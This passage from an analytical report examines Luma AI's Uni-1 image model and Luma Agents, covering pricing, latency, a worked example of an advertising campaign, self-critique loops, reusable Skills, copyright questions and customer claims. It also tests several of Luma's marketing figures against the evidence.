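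The difference in resolution matters to customers who need large pictures. Nano Banana 2 costs about 50% more at 2048×2048 than at 1024×1024. If Microsoft and Meta charged the same premium, MAI-Image-2.6 would cost about $0.058, more than the standard Uni-1.1, while Muse Image would still cost only $0.015.

Quality settings affect price even more than resolution does. Artificial Analysis prices GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at $0.211 per image at its maximum setting. In November, the same model ranked first on Arena's text-to-image board at a median cost of $0.04 per image. Arena doesn't give the size of those images, but at that price OpenAI's best-rated model costs about the same as Luma's cheaper one. Arena has too little cost data on Uni-1.1 Max to include it in the comparison.

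### "Less than half the latency"

Latency is the time between sending a request and getting the image. Luma reports a latency of about 31 seconds for Uni-1.1, so a rival would have to take more than 62 seconds for the claim to be true.

Nano Banana 2 takes four to six seconds, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. Uni-1.1 therefore takes five to eight times as long as one of its most obvious competitors. Some models may well take over a minute at their highest quality settings, and the claim would be true of those, but Luma published no measurements of other models.

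Even 31 seconds is optimistic as a typical time, since Luma tells developers to expect 30 to 60 seconds and to give up on a request after about two minutes. Web search adds a few seconds. Customers who pay per picture have no guaranteed speed and share capacity with everyone else, so they may hit limits at busy times.

The delay matters a lot to a designer who looks at each picture before deciding on the next change. Ten edits in a row would take at least five minutes with Uni-1.1 and about one minute with Nano Banana 2. The delay matters little to a company making hundreds of product pictures overnight, which can send many requests at once.

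## How do Luma Agents carry out a creative project?

Luma's guides to its agents are detailed enough to follow a campaign from start to finish. This section follows the launch of a canned sparkling water. Barona's *Luma Scenes Complete Guide* supplies the brief for the film, which opens on a chilled can beside sliced citrus in a bright Mediterranean kitchen. A hand opens the can, water pours over ice, and the film closes on the can with its logo. The rest of the order, invented for this example, requires the agency to deliver the film in widescreen and vertical formats, in English, French and German.

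### From brief to delivery

The procedure in these steps is Luma's, and the details of this campaign are illustration.

1. The agent asks a few questions about style, format, audience and tone, and looks up references. It then proposes several complete concepts and writes up the chosen one on the board as a brief, shot list or storyboard outline, according to Barona's *Research Before Create*. For the can, the concepts might be a kitchen at noon, a terrace party and a beach.
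2. The team can develop several concepts at the same time, in one session or in separate chats. This agency makes a few still pictures for each and drops two concepts before it pays for any video.
3. The agent prepares reference pictures of any character who appears in several shots, seen from the front, side and back on a white background. The agency uploads photographs of the real can and instructs the agent to keep it unchanged.
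4. For each shot, the agent makes two keyframes, which are pictures of the first and last moments. The art director sees a silver can that should be matte black and asks for that change alone.
5. A video model turns each pair of keyframes into a clip, and an audio model makes the music and voiceover.
6. The agent joins the clips, sound, captions and end card into one film. It adds the brand name as an overlay, because image models often misspell text.
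7. The team watches the film and asks for changes to particular shots. The agent remakes those shots and joins the film again.
8. The agent reframes the approved film for vertical screens and translates the voiceover. The French and German versions also need new end cards.
9. The client reviews the work through a view-only link to the board, and a person approves it for release.

Roebuck's May 2026 support guide, *How Do I Get the Best Results Working with Luma Agents?*, lists how long each phase takes. Planning takes one or two minutes. Character references, keyframes and video clips take three to five minutes each, audio takes one or two, and assembly takes two to four. The total is 13 to 23 minutes, close to the guide's estimate of 15 to 25 minutes for a 30- to 40-second commercial with six or more characters. These times probably leave out most of the time people spend reviewing and asking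 for changes.

They also don't show how often the result is usable. Luma (2026) described the usual experience of AI video as "10 generations (or more) for one usable spot" when it introduced a storyboard tool called Scenes on 11 August, five months after launching agents that evaluate and refine their own work.

Scenes reduces the waste by letting people approve every keyframe before any video model runs and replace one frame without changing the others. If each frame in an eight-frame storyboard has a 90% chance of being acceptable, all eight will be acceptable only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. Remaking the whole storyboard until every frame is acceptable would take about 8 / 0.43 ≈ 19 frames on average, while replacing only the bad ones would take about 8 / 0.9 ≈ 9.

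### What the board keeps

Luma calls everything the agent can draw on during a project "shared context". Much of it is on the board, including the brief, references, the team's notes and all earlier versions. The agent can search the board by description, so a request for "the neon city video with rain" finds the right clip. Each generated picture also has a record of its source image, model, resolution and exact prompt.

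Within this context, a team can name characters, products and logos as Master Reference Assets, which the agent should preserve in every variation. Luma AI adds that consistency improves when users clearly define what must stay the same, so the agent apparently can't work this out reliably from the context alone. One common problem Roebuck lists is that characters look different from shot to shot because the agent didn't use their reference pictures consistently.

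Large boards can also slow down or crash the browser, and Roebuck's remedy is to start a new board. Luma doesn't explain how much of the agent's memory of a project carries over, which matters for a campaign with hundreds of pictures.

People who share a board can draw on a picture, point an arrow at a fault or leave a note beside it. Barona's *Multiplayer Boards* lists two roles, viewers, who can only look, and editors, who can generate and change material. A third role, for people who comment without editing, was still "coming soon". Until it arrives, the water company's marketing manager needs the editor role to write "logo too small" on the board, and that role also allows changes to the film.

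### Which model gets the job?

At launch, Luma named eight models or services that its agents coordinate, seven of them from other companies:

| Model or service | Company | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ray3.14 | Luma | Video |
| Veo 3 | Google | Video |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | Video |
| Kling 2.6 | Kuaishou | Video |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | Images |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | Images |
| Seedream | ByteDance | Images |
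| ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs | Voices, music and sound effects |

Luma hasn't published how the agent chooses among them when the user doesn't name one, but its description of Scenes, where the user makes the choice, suggests how the model affects the video. Luma's newer video model, Ray 3.2, tends to produce several short clips without sound. ByteDance's Seedance 2 often produces one clip of ten to fifteen seconds and can include a voiceover. Ray 3.2 would suit quick cuts between the can, the hand and the ice, while Seedance 2 would suit a single slow pour with a narrator.

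Routing lets Luma replace a model when a better one comes out. A later list on its product page has 14 entries, 11 from other companies, and no longer includes Sora 2. Luma then published guides to Kling 4.0 in October and Seedream 5.5 in November.

Routing also gives Luma a conflict of interest. It presumably pays other companies when an agent uses their models, so it has a reason to favour its own. But several cheaper image models scored higher than Uni-1.1 Max in the blind votes of September 2026. An agent that always picked the best model would therefore often choose another company's. Luma doesn't publish how often its agents choose each model.

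### A chain of models after all

Luma criticizes pipelines, but the water campaign passes from an image model to a video model, then to an audio model and finally to software that assembles the film. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, lists the eight models between which the agents hand over work, yet in the same article it wrote that context survives from brief to execution "because there is no handoff between systems". That isn't true of this campaign, though it may be true of a single picture from Uni-1.

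Luma's best reply is that a directing model could catch mistakes that a simple pipeline would pass from the first step to the later ones. The director would keep the whole brief, the references and all the results. It could give each specialist the material that matters for its step, compare each result with the original brief, and try again if something was wrong. If the video model turned the black can silver, the director could check the result against the photograph of the real can.

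The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the handovers. The video model receives only a prompt and some pictures, without the months of discussion behind them. If the client hates slow motion, the director has to remember that and put it in the prompt.

Luma could be right about the value of shared context and still not need a unified model such as Uni-1 to provide it. The director needs to read text and images, write instructions and judge results, but other models can generate the images. Yang and colleagues' RISE-Agent, which matched Uni-1 on difficult edits in English, used a separate language model for planning and another model for checking.

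### What does Uni-1 do inside the agents?

Luma's more practical documents describe a smaller role for Uni-1 than its launch release suggests. The release describes the agents as "built on Unified Intelligence" and Uni-1 as the first model with that architecture, which would lead most readers to think that Uni-1 directs the agents.

Barona's welcome guide lists Uni-1 among the "specialized image models" to which agents send work, along with Nano Banana, Seedream and GPT Image. An earlier version, Barona's *The New Luma Agents* (2026), dated a week before the launch, lists "Luma Omni" instead, which may have been an earlier name for Uni-1. According to Roebuck's *How does the Uni-1 API relate to Dream Machine?*, from May, Uni-1 "handles image generation and editing" and is available through Luma Agents. Users can also select Uni-1 from an image creation menu without using an agent, according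 to Barona's *Uni-1 Start Guide* (2026).

The best evidence for a larger role is Scenes, which Luma describes as "powered by Uni-1". Scenes turns a brief into a sequence of keyframes and generates them together, so the kitchen and the can should look the same throughout. This requires some planning as well as drawing, so one model that handles both text and images should be useful.

Even Scenes can handle only about ten frames, including the reference pictures. Uni-1's API has a similar limit of nine references and one new picture, so the cap may reflect how many images the model can process at once. Scenes also has no way to apply a change to every frame. If the client switches from a black can to a blue one, someone has to correct each keyframe that shows it, whereas a director who understood the whole sequence should be able to make the change from one instruction.

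Uni-1 also works only with text and images, so it could read a transcript of the French voiceover but couldn't assess the narrator's tone. Most likely, a separate language model runs the conversation and chooses the tools, while Uni-1 generates images and plans storyboards in Scenes. This is an inference, because Luma hasn't named the model that directs its agents.

### Checking work that has no right answer

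Luma says its agents improve their results through "iterative self-critique". In this kind of loop, an agent makes something, evaluates it, revises it and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Coding agents made this method familiar. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the team behind Anthropic's Claude Code on a typical case, in which an agent asked for a like button reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it judges will work.

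A software test can check that clicking a button raises a count from 7 to 8, but no such test can establish that a film about sparkling water is refreshing. The software test's result doesn't depend on taste. Such tests can miss faults, but they give the agent a definite reason to continue or stop.

Without one, an agent may keep working but make no progress. According to an essay from a16z (Andreessen Horowitz, a Luma investor), a model can revise a picture repeatedly without noticing that the last three versions were different but no better.

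A second model can judge the output. The course *AI Agents for Image and Video Generation*, which DeepLearning.AI made with Google, teaches a version where the agent generates several options from a style guide and repeats until one passes a quality threshold. Anthropic describes a more detailed version for designing web pages. One agent built a page, and another explored it, took screenshots, scored it against written criteria and wrote a critique for the first agent. The criteria penalised generic-looking "AI slop" and gave extra weight to design and originality. The engineer also gave the judging agent examples with detailed scores, so that its scores would stay close to the engineer's own preferences.

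For the water film, the criteria might be that the can stays matte black, the logo is readable for two seconds and the kitchen feels like the Mediterranean. An agent's judgement on the last of these will be much less reliable than a software test, and this limits what the loop can achieve. Suppose a share p of attempts are usable, the judge accepts a share a of the usable ones, and it wrongly accepts a share b of the rest. The chance that an accepted film is usable is then

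p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose one film in ten is usable (p = 0.1), in line with Luma's remark about ten generations, and the judge accepts 90% of the usable films (a = 0.9). If it also accepts 20% of the bad ones (b = 0.2), only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 33% of the films it approves are usable. If it accepts only 1% of the bad ones, 91% are. The values of a and b are invented, but they show why more rounds of self-critique don't help much when the critic accepts too many bad films.

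Software can strictly test some parts of an advertisement, such as a film's length, its dimensions and whether the picture moves. Roebuck's troubleshooting advice refers to "OffthreadVideo components", a term from Remotion, a toolkit for making videos with code. So the agents probably assemble the final film by writing a program, much as a coding agent would.

One fault listed in the support guide is therefore surprising. The finished film is sometimes a slideshow of still pictures, because the program used image elements where it should have used video. A simple comparison of successive frames would catch this, yet Roebuck tells users to spot it and ask for a new version. Luma hasn't published what its agents check, which model does the checking or when the checking stops. Its documents don't show that the loop works well even on faults that software could detect.

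In practice, a person's approval takes the place of the test. The agent often presents a summary before production, which Roebuck calls the most important checkpoint. The keyframes are the next chance to catch mistakes. The guide also suggests telling the agent to make one item at a time and wait for approval, partly to prevent automatic retries, which use up the credits customers pay for. Individual plans range from $30 a month for 10,000 credits to $300 for 150,000. Luma returns the credits for failed generations, but probably not for pictures that merely look wrong.

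After release, an advertiser can show two versions to different audiences and compare sales, which is the closest thing to an objective test. This takes far longer than a software test, and by then the public has seen both versions.

### Saving the method as a Skill

The agency spent an afternoon getting the light on the can right and would like to use the same method for the company's lemon and grapefruit flavours. Luma (2026) introduced Skills for this purpose on 16 June. A Skill is a saved workflow that contains the user's material, the models and other tools it may use, and written instructions for applying them.

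The instructions are in ordinary language. A user can write them, describe the desired result in chat, or select a finished picture and ask the agent to turn it into a Skill. In that last case, the agent reconstructs how the picture was made from the record attached to it. Barona explains in *Luma Skills & Repeatable Workflows* that the agent may then ask what should stay fixed and what should change between runs. For the water company, the kitchen, camera angle and size of the can would stay fixed, while the label and the fruit would change.

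The agent may also run a test before saving the Skill. If the lemon can comes out too small, the designer can ask for a larger one and run the test again. Once the Skill works, a colleague can select a new photograph and call the Skill by name, perhaps with an extra instruction for that run. The agent can also choose a Skill itself, based on the description the Skill's creator wrote.

Skills can include several steps, such as making a still picture, animating it and cropping it for different platforms. A team can share skills through a link or as a file. Luma reminds users to import skills only from creators they trust, which is sensible because the agent will follow the instructions inside.

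Luma promises the "same level of quality" on every run, but written instructions can't guarantee that, because the agent still has to interpret them and the image and video models produce different results from one run to the next. Barona is more cautious and calls an untested Skill "still just a hypothesis". A Skill that fixes the choice of model should be more predictable than one that leaves it to the agent, but Luma has published no success rates for either.

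Luma advertises "fifty variants by end of day" on its homepage, and Skills may make that possible for still pictures. Barona warns users not to rely on large automated batches yet for films made in Scenes. The water company needs only six versions of its film (three languages in two formats), so it could reasonably make them one at a time.

### Who owns the advertisement?

According to Luma's launch release, large customers keep full ownership of the intellectual property, and software screens material to reduce the risk of copyright infringement. Luma also provides "legal trace documentation" of human involvement and requires a person to review work before it is made public.

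The release doesn't explain how the screening works or how often it misses something. For example, the screening would need to catch a kitchen scene that closely copies a photographer's published work, but no software has a complete collection of protected pictures to compare against. The release also doesn't mention indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone sues.

Ownership is more complicated than the release suggests, because a contract can establish that Luma has no claim to the film but can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. US copyright protects only what a human author created. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. In the Office's view, writing a longer prompt or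 trying again until a good picture appears doesn't change this.

The U.S. Copyright Office still accepts copyright in what people contribute themselves: their own work that remains visible in the result, their creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and their sufficiently creative changes to it. Its 2023 decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* protected the author's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images, which came from Midjourney.

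On that reasoning, the water company could probably claim copyright in the photographs its agency took of the can, a copywriter's script and the creative editing of the film. It might have no copyright in the generated kitchen. A rival could be in legal trouble for copying the whole film, but might not be for reusing only the kitchen. Trademark law protects the logo separately.

Records of human involvement matter because the US Copyright Office decides each case on its facts. Its 2023 registration guidance also requires applicants to disclose any generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what the human author contributed. A log showing only fifty prompts and a click on "approve" would be poor evidence of authorship. It would be much better evidence if it included an art director's sketch, a hand-edited frame and the reasons for the order of the shots.

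A required review before release can stop a misspelled label or a copied character from reaching the public, but approving a finished film doesn't make the reviewer its author. Customers may be able to copyright less of the result when the agents do more of the creative work.

### Adobe's assistant

In April 2026, Adobe announced a close competitor called the Firefly AI Assistant. Adobe's *The age of creative agents* describes an agent that takes instructions in conversation and works across its existing programs, including Photoshop for pictures and Premiere for video. As with Luma, the user acts as creative director while the agent coordinates "various models, tools and production processes". Adobe doesn't tie this to a claim that one model should do everything, so it avoids Luma's contradiction over chaining.

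Luma began with models and built a workspace around them. Adobe already had the programs that many designers use, and on 18 June Adobe (2026) announced assistants inside Premiere, Photoshop, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io. The same day, it previewed a version of Firefly with persistent context and reusable assets, similar to Luma's shared context, but this was still in private beta more than three months after Luma Agents had launched.

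Adobe's advantage is that a designer can take over at any point and finish the work by hand with professional tools. For the water campaign, a designer might repaint the reflections on the can in Photoshop or recut the pour in Premiere. Such changes can fix an agent's mistakes, and the customer can also copyright them if they are creative enough.

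## What have agencies and brands gained from Luma Agents?

Luma's customers report faster pitches, cheaper production and at least one film they couldn't otherwise have afforded. Most of the figures come from Luma or from agencies that appear in its marketing, and few compare the same job done with and without the agents.

### Partnerships and finished work

Luma signed its two main agency partnerships before it launched the agents. On 11 February 2026, Luma AI (2026) announced that it would be the "preferred" generative AI partner of Publicis Groupe Middle East, which employs 3,600 people. A "preferred" partnership leaves the agency free to use Luma's competitors. The announcement describes the partners' plans but names no finished advertisement.

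Eight days later, Serviceplan Group (2026) announced that it would use Luma across its global operations. Alexander Schill, the group's global chief creative officer, said in Luma AI's March launch release that Luma was helping teams in more than 20 countries. Serviceplan is represented in 24 countries, so those teams cover nearly the whole network.

VentureBeat adds three brands with which Luma had "begun rolling out" the agents, a phrase that could describe anything from a small trial to daily use. The public evidence for each customer varies a lot:

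| Customer | What the announcements and case studies describe |
|---|---|
| Mazda | A finished commercial, made by the agency Boundless |
| Serviceplan Group | A signed partnership, staff training and faster concept work |
| Publicis Groupe Middle East | A signed partnership |
| Humain | A partnership on Arabic-language models (Humain is also a Luma investor) |
| Adidas | A mention by Luma's chief executive |

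Adidas is not among the eight customers on Luma AI's home page. It may have tried the agents and stopped, or it may not let suppliers use its name in advertising.

### The Mazda film

Boundless, an independent agency in Johannesburg, made the Mazda film to mark the MX-5 sports car's return to South Africa. The camera stays still while one driver after another passes, from the late 1980s to today, and the car changes with each generation. According to Luma AI's *South African Agency Boundless Delivers Mazda's First AI-produced Commercial Using Luma Agents* (2026), the work took less than two weeks from first brief to final approval.

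Luma AI's *How Boundless Made Mazda's First AI-Produced Commercial in Under Two Weeks* (2026) explains that the team still used a camera to shoot real reference material, which they then extended and assembled in Luma. People in London, Johannesburg and Brazil shared a board, so Mazda could approve the film in stages.

The same case study advertises more than $1.2 million in "production cost avoided". This is an estimate by Roanna Williams, the agency's co-chief creative officer, who said a conventional shoot with 50 scenes would have cost over 20 million rand. But Boundless didn't have that money and would probably have made a smaller film without AI, so the real gain was a more ambitious film on a modest budget. Luma hasn't published what the film actually cost or whether it sold any cars. Mazda was satisfied enough to sign a longer agreement with the agency.

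### The $15 million campaign

The best-known claim about the agents comes from Amit Jain, Luma's chief executive, who told TechCrunch about a "$15 million, year-long ad campaign" for an unnamed brand. According to VentureBeat, Luma Agents turned what would have been that campaign into localised advertisements for several countries. The work took 40 hours, cost less than $20,000 and passed the brand's internal quality checks.

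The $15 million budget is 750 times the $20,000, but the two sums probably cover different things. A $15 million campaign budget could include the cost of placing the advertisements, research, strategy and performers' fees. The $20,000 can't have paid for placing many advertisements in several countries. "Localised" also suggests that the agents adapted existing material, in which case someone had already paid for the idea and the original film.

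The phrase "what would have been" also leaves open whether the larger campaign ever existed. If it didn't, the $15 million is an estimate, like the one for Mazda. "Year-long" is ambiguous too, since it could mean how long the advertisements would run or how long they would take to make.

An invented budget for a campaign in ten countries illustrates how much this matters:

| Item | Conventional cost |
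|---|---|
| Media | $10.0 million |
| Strategy and research | $1.0 million |
| Performers and music | $1.5 million |
| Main film | $1.5 million |
| Ten local versions | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$15.0 million** |

If the agents made only the local versions, their $20,000 would replace $1 million. That would cut the cost of this one item 50-fold, but the cost of the whole campaign by only 6.5%. If the agents also replaced the main film, the performers and the music, the total would fall by about 27%.

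A like-for-like comparison would start from the same brief and require the same number of advertisements, in the same formats and approved to the same standard. It would leave media out of both totals and calculate

cost per approved advertisement = (software + staff time + rights + outside services) / number approved

Five people working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would use up the whole $20,000 before the agency paid for any software. Jain's figure therefore implies a very small team, low hourly rates or a total that leaves out salaries.

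Other claims about AI-made commercials are more modest, though some come from companies that also sell the technology. Google Cloud reports that a fully AI-made commercial for the carmaker GWM in Brazil took 56 days, about half the usual time, and cost as little as a tenth of a conventional shoot. PPC Land's *Luma launches AI agents that handle full creative projects end to end* (2026) cites research in which AI-assisted production cut costs by up to 60% and took roughly ten days instead of weeks.

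| Example | Time with AI | Claimed cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's unnamed brand | 40 hours | More than 99.8% |
| GWM in Brazil | 56 days | Up to 90% |
| Research cited by PPC Land | About 10 days | Up to 60% |

In Jain's example, the work would cost less than 0.2% of the original amount, compared with 10% at best for GWM. The sums more likely cover different things, because it is hard to see how the agents could be that much more efficient at the same task.

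### Quicker pitches

Serviceplan's gains are mostly in pitching, where an agency must convince a client before anyone makes the final advertisement. Luma AI's *How Serviceplan Cut Concept Time From 2 Months to 3 Days* (2026) reports that visualising a concept used to take about two months and €50,000, and that the agency now has a near-finished version in about three days. The case study doesn't give the new cost.

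It also claims that more than 6,500 people have trained on Luma, the same number as the group's entire staff. The figure probably includes everyone with access to the training, since a group that size will have accountants and media buyers who have little reason to generate images.

A creative director at Serviceplan MAKE, one of the group's agencies, says that showing a client an idea used to require physical products, studio shoots and heavy retouching. Luma AI's *How Serviceplan MAKE Uses Luma to Put Creativity First* (2026) reports that several days of studio work now take one day, and that the team spends more time challenging its ideas before visualising them.

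Smaller agencies describe a similar benefit. Boundless now takes three or four fully developed ideas to a pitch instead of one. Uncharted, a new agency with a small founding team, can visualise an idea in hours, which lets it try bolder ones, according to Luma AI's *How Uncharted Builds Braver Creative Work, Global From Day One, With Luma* (2026).

Some of this advantage will disappear as competitors adopt the same tools. If four equally good agencies compete for a contract, each has a 25% chance of winning, whether they all bring one idea or all bring four. Bringing four gives the client a better choice, but the agencies do more work for the same chance.

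### A 75% drop in the cost of a customer

Aperture, an agency that helps companies grow, has the most striking result from advertisements that actually ran. One unnamed client's cost per new customer fell by more than 75% while its advertising spending rose ninefold, according to Luma AI's *How Aperture Drove a 75% CPA Drop and 9x Scale* (2026). If both figures cover the same period, the client gained at least 36 times as many customers (9 / 0.25 = 36). That would be extraordinary, because new customers usually become more expensive to find as spending rises, so the lowest cost may date from before spending peaked.

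Luma isn't consistent about what fell by 75%. Luma AI's *Case Studies* index page labels the same figure "lower production cost", which is a different measure, since an advertisement can be cheap to make and still bring in few customers.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Aperture built its own software, which records what worked in earlier campaigns and suggests new briefs. A strategist approves each brief, and the software then sends requests directly to Luma's image and video models. Better briefs could explain part of the improvement, and Aperture's software, rather than Luma Agents, coordinates this work.

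Making more advertisements could also help. The index page mentions 400 pieces of advertising material in eight hours. Suppose one advertisement in 20 is a hit. An agency that tests ten has a 40% chance of finding at least one hit (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while an agency that tests 100 has a 99% chance. Cheap production can therefore improve a campaign even if the average advertisement is no better.

### Do people respond to AI-made advertisements?

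Research from outside Luma is fairly encouraging. PPC Land summarises findings from early 2026 that AI-generated advertisements perform as well as human-made ones, provided they don't look obviously AI-generated. On Taboola, which places advertisements on publishers' websites, AI-generated advertisements kept click-through rates level or raised them without reducing conversions, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up. They did particularly well in food and drink and in personal finance.

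The roughly 600 million people who use Taboola's network each day are its audience, not the study's sample. The results also apply better to advertisements beside news articles than to films like Mazda's. The proviso about looking AI-generated matters to Luma's customers because an agency that makes hundreds of variants in a day has little time to remove the ones that look artificial.

An agency could run its own test by showing AI-made and conventional advertisements to randomly chosen halves of the same audience. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 95% level, the number of people needed in each half is about

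n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

That is roughly 330,000 people for a rise from 0.50% to 0.55%. Large online campaigns easily reach that many, so Aperture's client could have kept showing its old ads to part of its audience and measured the difference. The case study describes no such comparison.

It is less clear how common these advertisements have become. According to the same article, the advertising industry body IAB reported in July 2025 that 86% of buyers used or planned to use generative AI for video advertisements, and projected that AI would produce 40% of all advertisements by 2026. The first figure includes buyers who only planned to use it, and the second is a forecast.

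### A million dollars for a Gold Lion

Luma also sought recognition from the advertising industry. On 2 February, Luma AI (2026) announced the Dream Brief, a competition offering $1 million for work made with its tools that won a Gold Lion at Cannes in June. The Cannes Lions are the industry's best-known awards. AI was a sensitive subject there because the previous year's festival had disqualified several winners after a scandal over AI misuse, according to MediaPost's *Luma Brief Offers $1M For Lions Winning Ad At This Year's Festival* (2026).

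Entries had to be commercials for Luma, run at least ten seconds, and draw at least 70% of their material from Luma's platform. Nearly 400 arrived in under two months, and Luma paid to enter 21 of them at Cannes, according to Luma AI's *Luma Submits 21 AI-Generated Finalists to Cannes Lions After Inspiring 400 Ads*. Participants logged over 10,000 hours, or about 25 per entry, although the total may include time from people who never finished an entry. "Several" entries were made entirely on Luma's platform, which implies that most used other tools too.

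The company's main example is *Adrenaline Junkies*, an 85-shot film based on an idea from the 1990s by the creative directors Hal Curtis and Chuck McBride. Curtis, who had never used AI before, found it useful for trying out an idea and for flexibility during production, but said the work still needed a story and experienced people to make choices.

Luma doesn't appear to have announced a winner. Hall (2026), in *Mother wins Film Grand Prix, Ogilvy is top network*, reports that a Super Bowl commercial for Anthropic by the agency Mother won the top prize for film. One of Luma's finalists could still have won a Gold Lion, since the festival awards those separately.

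Even if none of the 21 films won a Gold Lion, that would be weak evidence against the tools, because Gold Lions are rare. If each film had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one win would be 19%. The competition also had no outside client who could reject a film or demand changes, so it was a poor test of ordinary agency work.

### Innovative Dreams

Luma's most ambitious partnership is in film and television. On 16 April, Luma and Wonder Project, a studio that makes programmes for religious audiences, launched Innovative Dreams, which offers production services and visual effects to other studios. The new company belongs to Wonder Project's studio division, and its founder, the director Jon Erwin, runs it.

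Innovative Dreams films live actors in digital surroundings that they can see and react to. Luma AI's *Wonder Project and Luma Launch Innovative Dreams* (2026) identifies the first production as *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part special starring Ben Kingsley and shot entirely on a virtual stage. Luma develops tools for this process, including Luma Agents. The announcement doesn't specify which shots used the agents or what the agents saved.

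Amazon backs both Innovative Dreams and Luma through its cloud division, is a partner on *Moses* through its film studio, and carries the programme on Prime Video. These ties make the project weaker evidence of demand than a contract from an unconnected studio would be.

### More capacity or less work?

Schill says in Luma AI's Serviceplan case study that any agency not adopting AI "will die." According to the case study, teams are using the extra capacity to take on more work, and the group hasn't cut staff. Uncharted's founder, Laura Jordan Bambach, expects people to remain essential: "AI will build you a faster horse. It will never invent you the car."

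In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg described a future in which agencies would have much less to do. According to PPC Land, Meta's chief executive imagined a business connecting a budget and stating an objective, after which Meta's systems would create the advertisements, choose the audience and improve the results. Meta would profit from this arrangement, just as Luma profits if agencies survive and buy its software. Publicis dismissed fears of such a future in July 2025, when it reported organic growth of 5.9%, though that was before its regional partnership with Luma.

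Agencies can also lose income without losing clients. Suppose Serviceplan had billed the old €50,000 by the hour, over 40 working days. At the same rates and with the same team, three days of work would bring in €3,750, and the agency would need about 13 jobs to earn what it once did from one. This is why Schill wants to charge for the quality of an idea instead of the hours spent on it. Clients may resist, since they know how quickly the work now gets done.

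The first people to lose work may be outside the agencies. Aperture wanted to produce more without relying on "costly external vendors", and Serviceplan MAKE now needs less studio time and retouching. The money saved would otherwise have gone to photographers, studios and retouchers. It's less clear that the Mazda film took work from anyone, because Boundless couldn't have afforded the full cast and crew anyway.

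## Has the single-model design been extended to video, sound and robots?

Several companies now have single models that combine video with sound, 3D scenes or robot actions, but Luma doesn't. In March, Luma called unified intelligence "the path to general intelligence" and wrote that Uni-1's design "naturally extends" from still images to video, voice agents and interactive world simulators, which generate a scene continuously while a user moves through it.

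The design is simple to extend in principle, because video or speech can join the same sequence as words and pictures, but the sequence becomes extremely long.

### How many tokens make a ten-second clip?

Google's developer page *Gemini Omni Flash* lists a rate of 24 frames per second for the Omni video model, so a ten-second clip has 240 frames. If each 16×16-pixel patch takes one token, a 1280×720 frame takes 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens and the clip takes 864,000. That is about 53 times as many tokens as a 2048×2048 image needs with the same patch size, and about 2,800 times as many pairs of tokens.

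Uni-1.1 takes about 31 seconds per image, so generating the 240 frames one after another would take just over two hours. At May's price of $0.0404 each, they would cost $9.70. The motion would probably flicker, because the model accepts at most nine earlier frames as references.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so video encoders usually compress across time as well as space. The saving is large:

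| Way of counting | Tokens per frame | Tokens for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One token per 16×16 patch | 3,600 | 864,000 |
| Luma's billing rate per picture | 2,000 | 480,000 |
| One token per 32×32 patch across four frames | 225 | 54,000 |
| Google's output limit | 241 | 57,920 |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, which lists limits of 57,920 output tokens and ten seconds per clip. If the token limit reflects what the model actually generates, Google uses about a fifteenth of the tokens in the first row. Tokens this coarse could lose fast movement. Four frames last a sixth of a second, long enough for a ball to hit a bat and leave it, and one set of tokens would have to describe all of that.

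Consistency is harder in video than in a single picture because viewers notice when something changes for no reason. If a red bicycle passes behind a building for two seconds, a model that continues the clip from only its final second has no record of the bicycle and may make it blue when it reappears. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, earlier models did extend clips from only the final second. The August version uses up to ten seconds and can extend a clip in steps to a total of 40 seconds. The bicycle could still change colour if it stayed out of sight for longer than ten seconds.

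Training also takes a lot of computing power. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) reports that video prediction accounts for over 95% of the computing used to train FLUX 3, which also makes images and sound. Sound makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p clip. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study of models trained on text and visual material together, found that vision needs much more data than language. A company that has trained a good model of text and still images therefore still has the more compute-intensive part of the work to do.

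### Luma's releases since March

On 1 June, Luma (2026) announced the Open Physical AI Lab, which will develop AI for robots. Luma says today's robots can only replay specific tasks in specific settings. Engineers often collect training examples by steering a robot remotely, but they can't do this for every task. Luma wants models to learn how the physical world works from the much larger supply of images, video and other material on the internet, then apply that knowledge to tasks they weren't trained on.

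Luma promises to let others use and modify the results. In *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*, Capelouto (2026) reports that the company will offer a platform on which other robotics labs can build, and that it isn't working on hardware. OpenAI has also turned to robots. It closed its video generator Sora earlier in the year but said it would keep using the technology for robotics.

In its announcement, Luma cites "mounting empirical evidence" from its unified models as a reason to expect success, but it links only to the Uni-1 product page as support. The closest Luma has come to publishing such evidence is Uni-1's gain in object detection, and detecting objects in a photograph is very different from physically handling them. By late November, Luma's home page listed no technical report on the lab's work.

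Eight days after announcing the lab, Luma (2026) released Ray3.2, a video model that makes clips of up to 20 seconds at 1080p. Users can set up to 16 keyframes per clip, and the model can carry over the facial expressions of up to eight actors from existing footage. Luma also opened an API for it. In the announcement, Luma presents Ray3.2 as an update to Ray3 and doesn't mention Uni-1.

Someone who wants to animate a picture from Uni-1 therefore has to pass it to a second model. In May, Luma AI dismissed joining separate models in this way as "plumbing, not reasoning".

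By late November, Luma had released no successor to Uni-1 other than the Uni-1.1 upgrade. Its home page still presented Uni-1 and Ray3.2 as two models and listed no voice model or world simulator. On the Uni-1 product page, Luma says only that it plans to add "modalities beyond image and text", and gives no date. This is weak evidence of its current plans, because the page still invites developers to join a waiting list for the API, which opened in May.

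### Diffusion for the pixels

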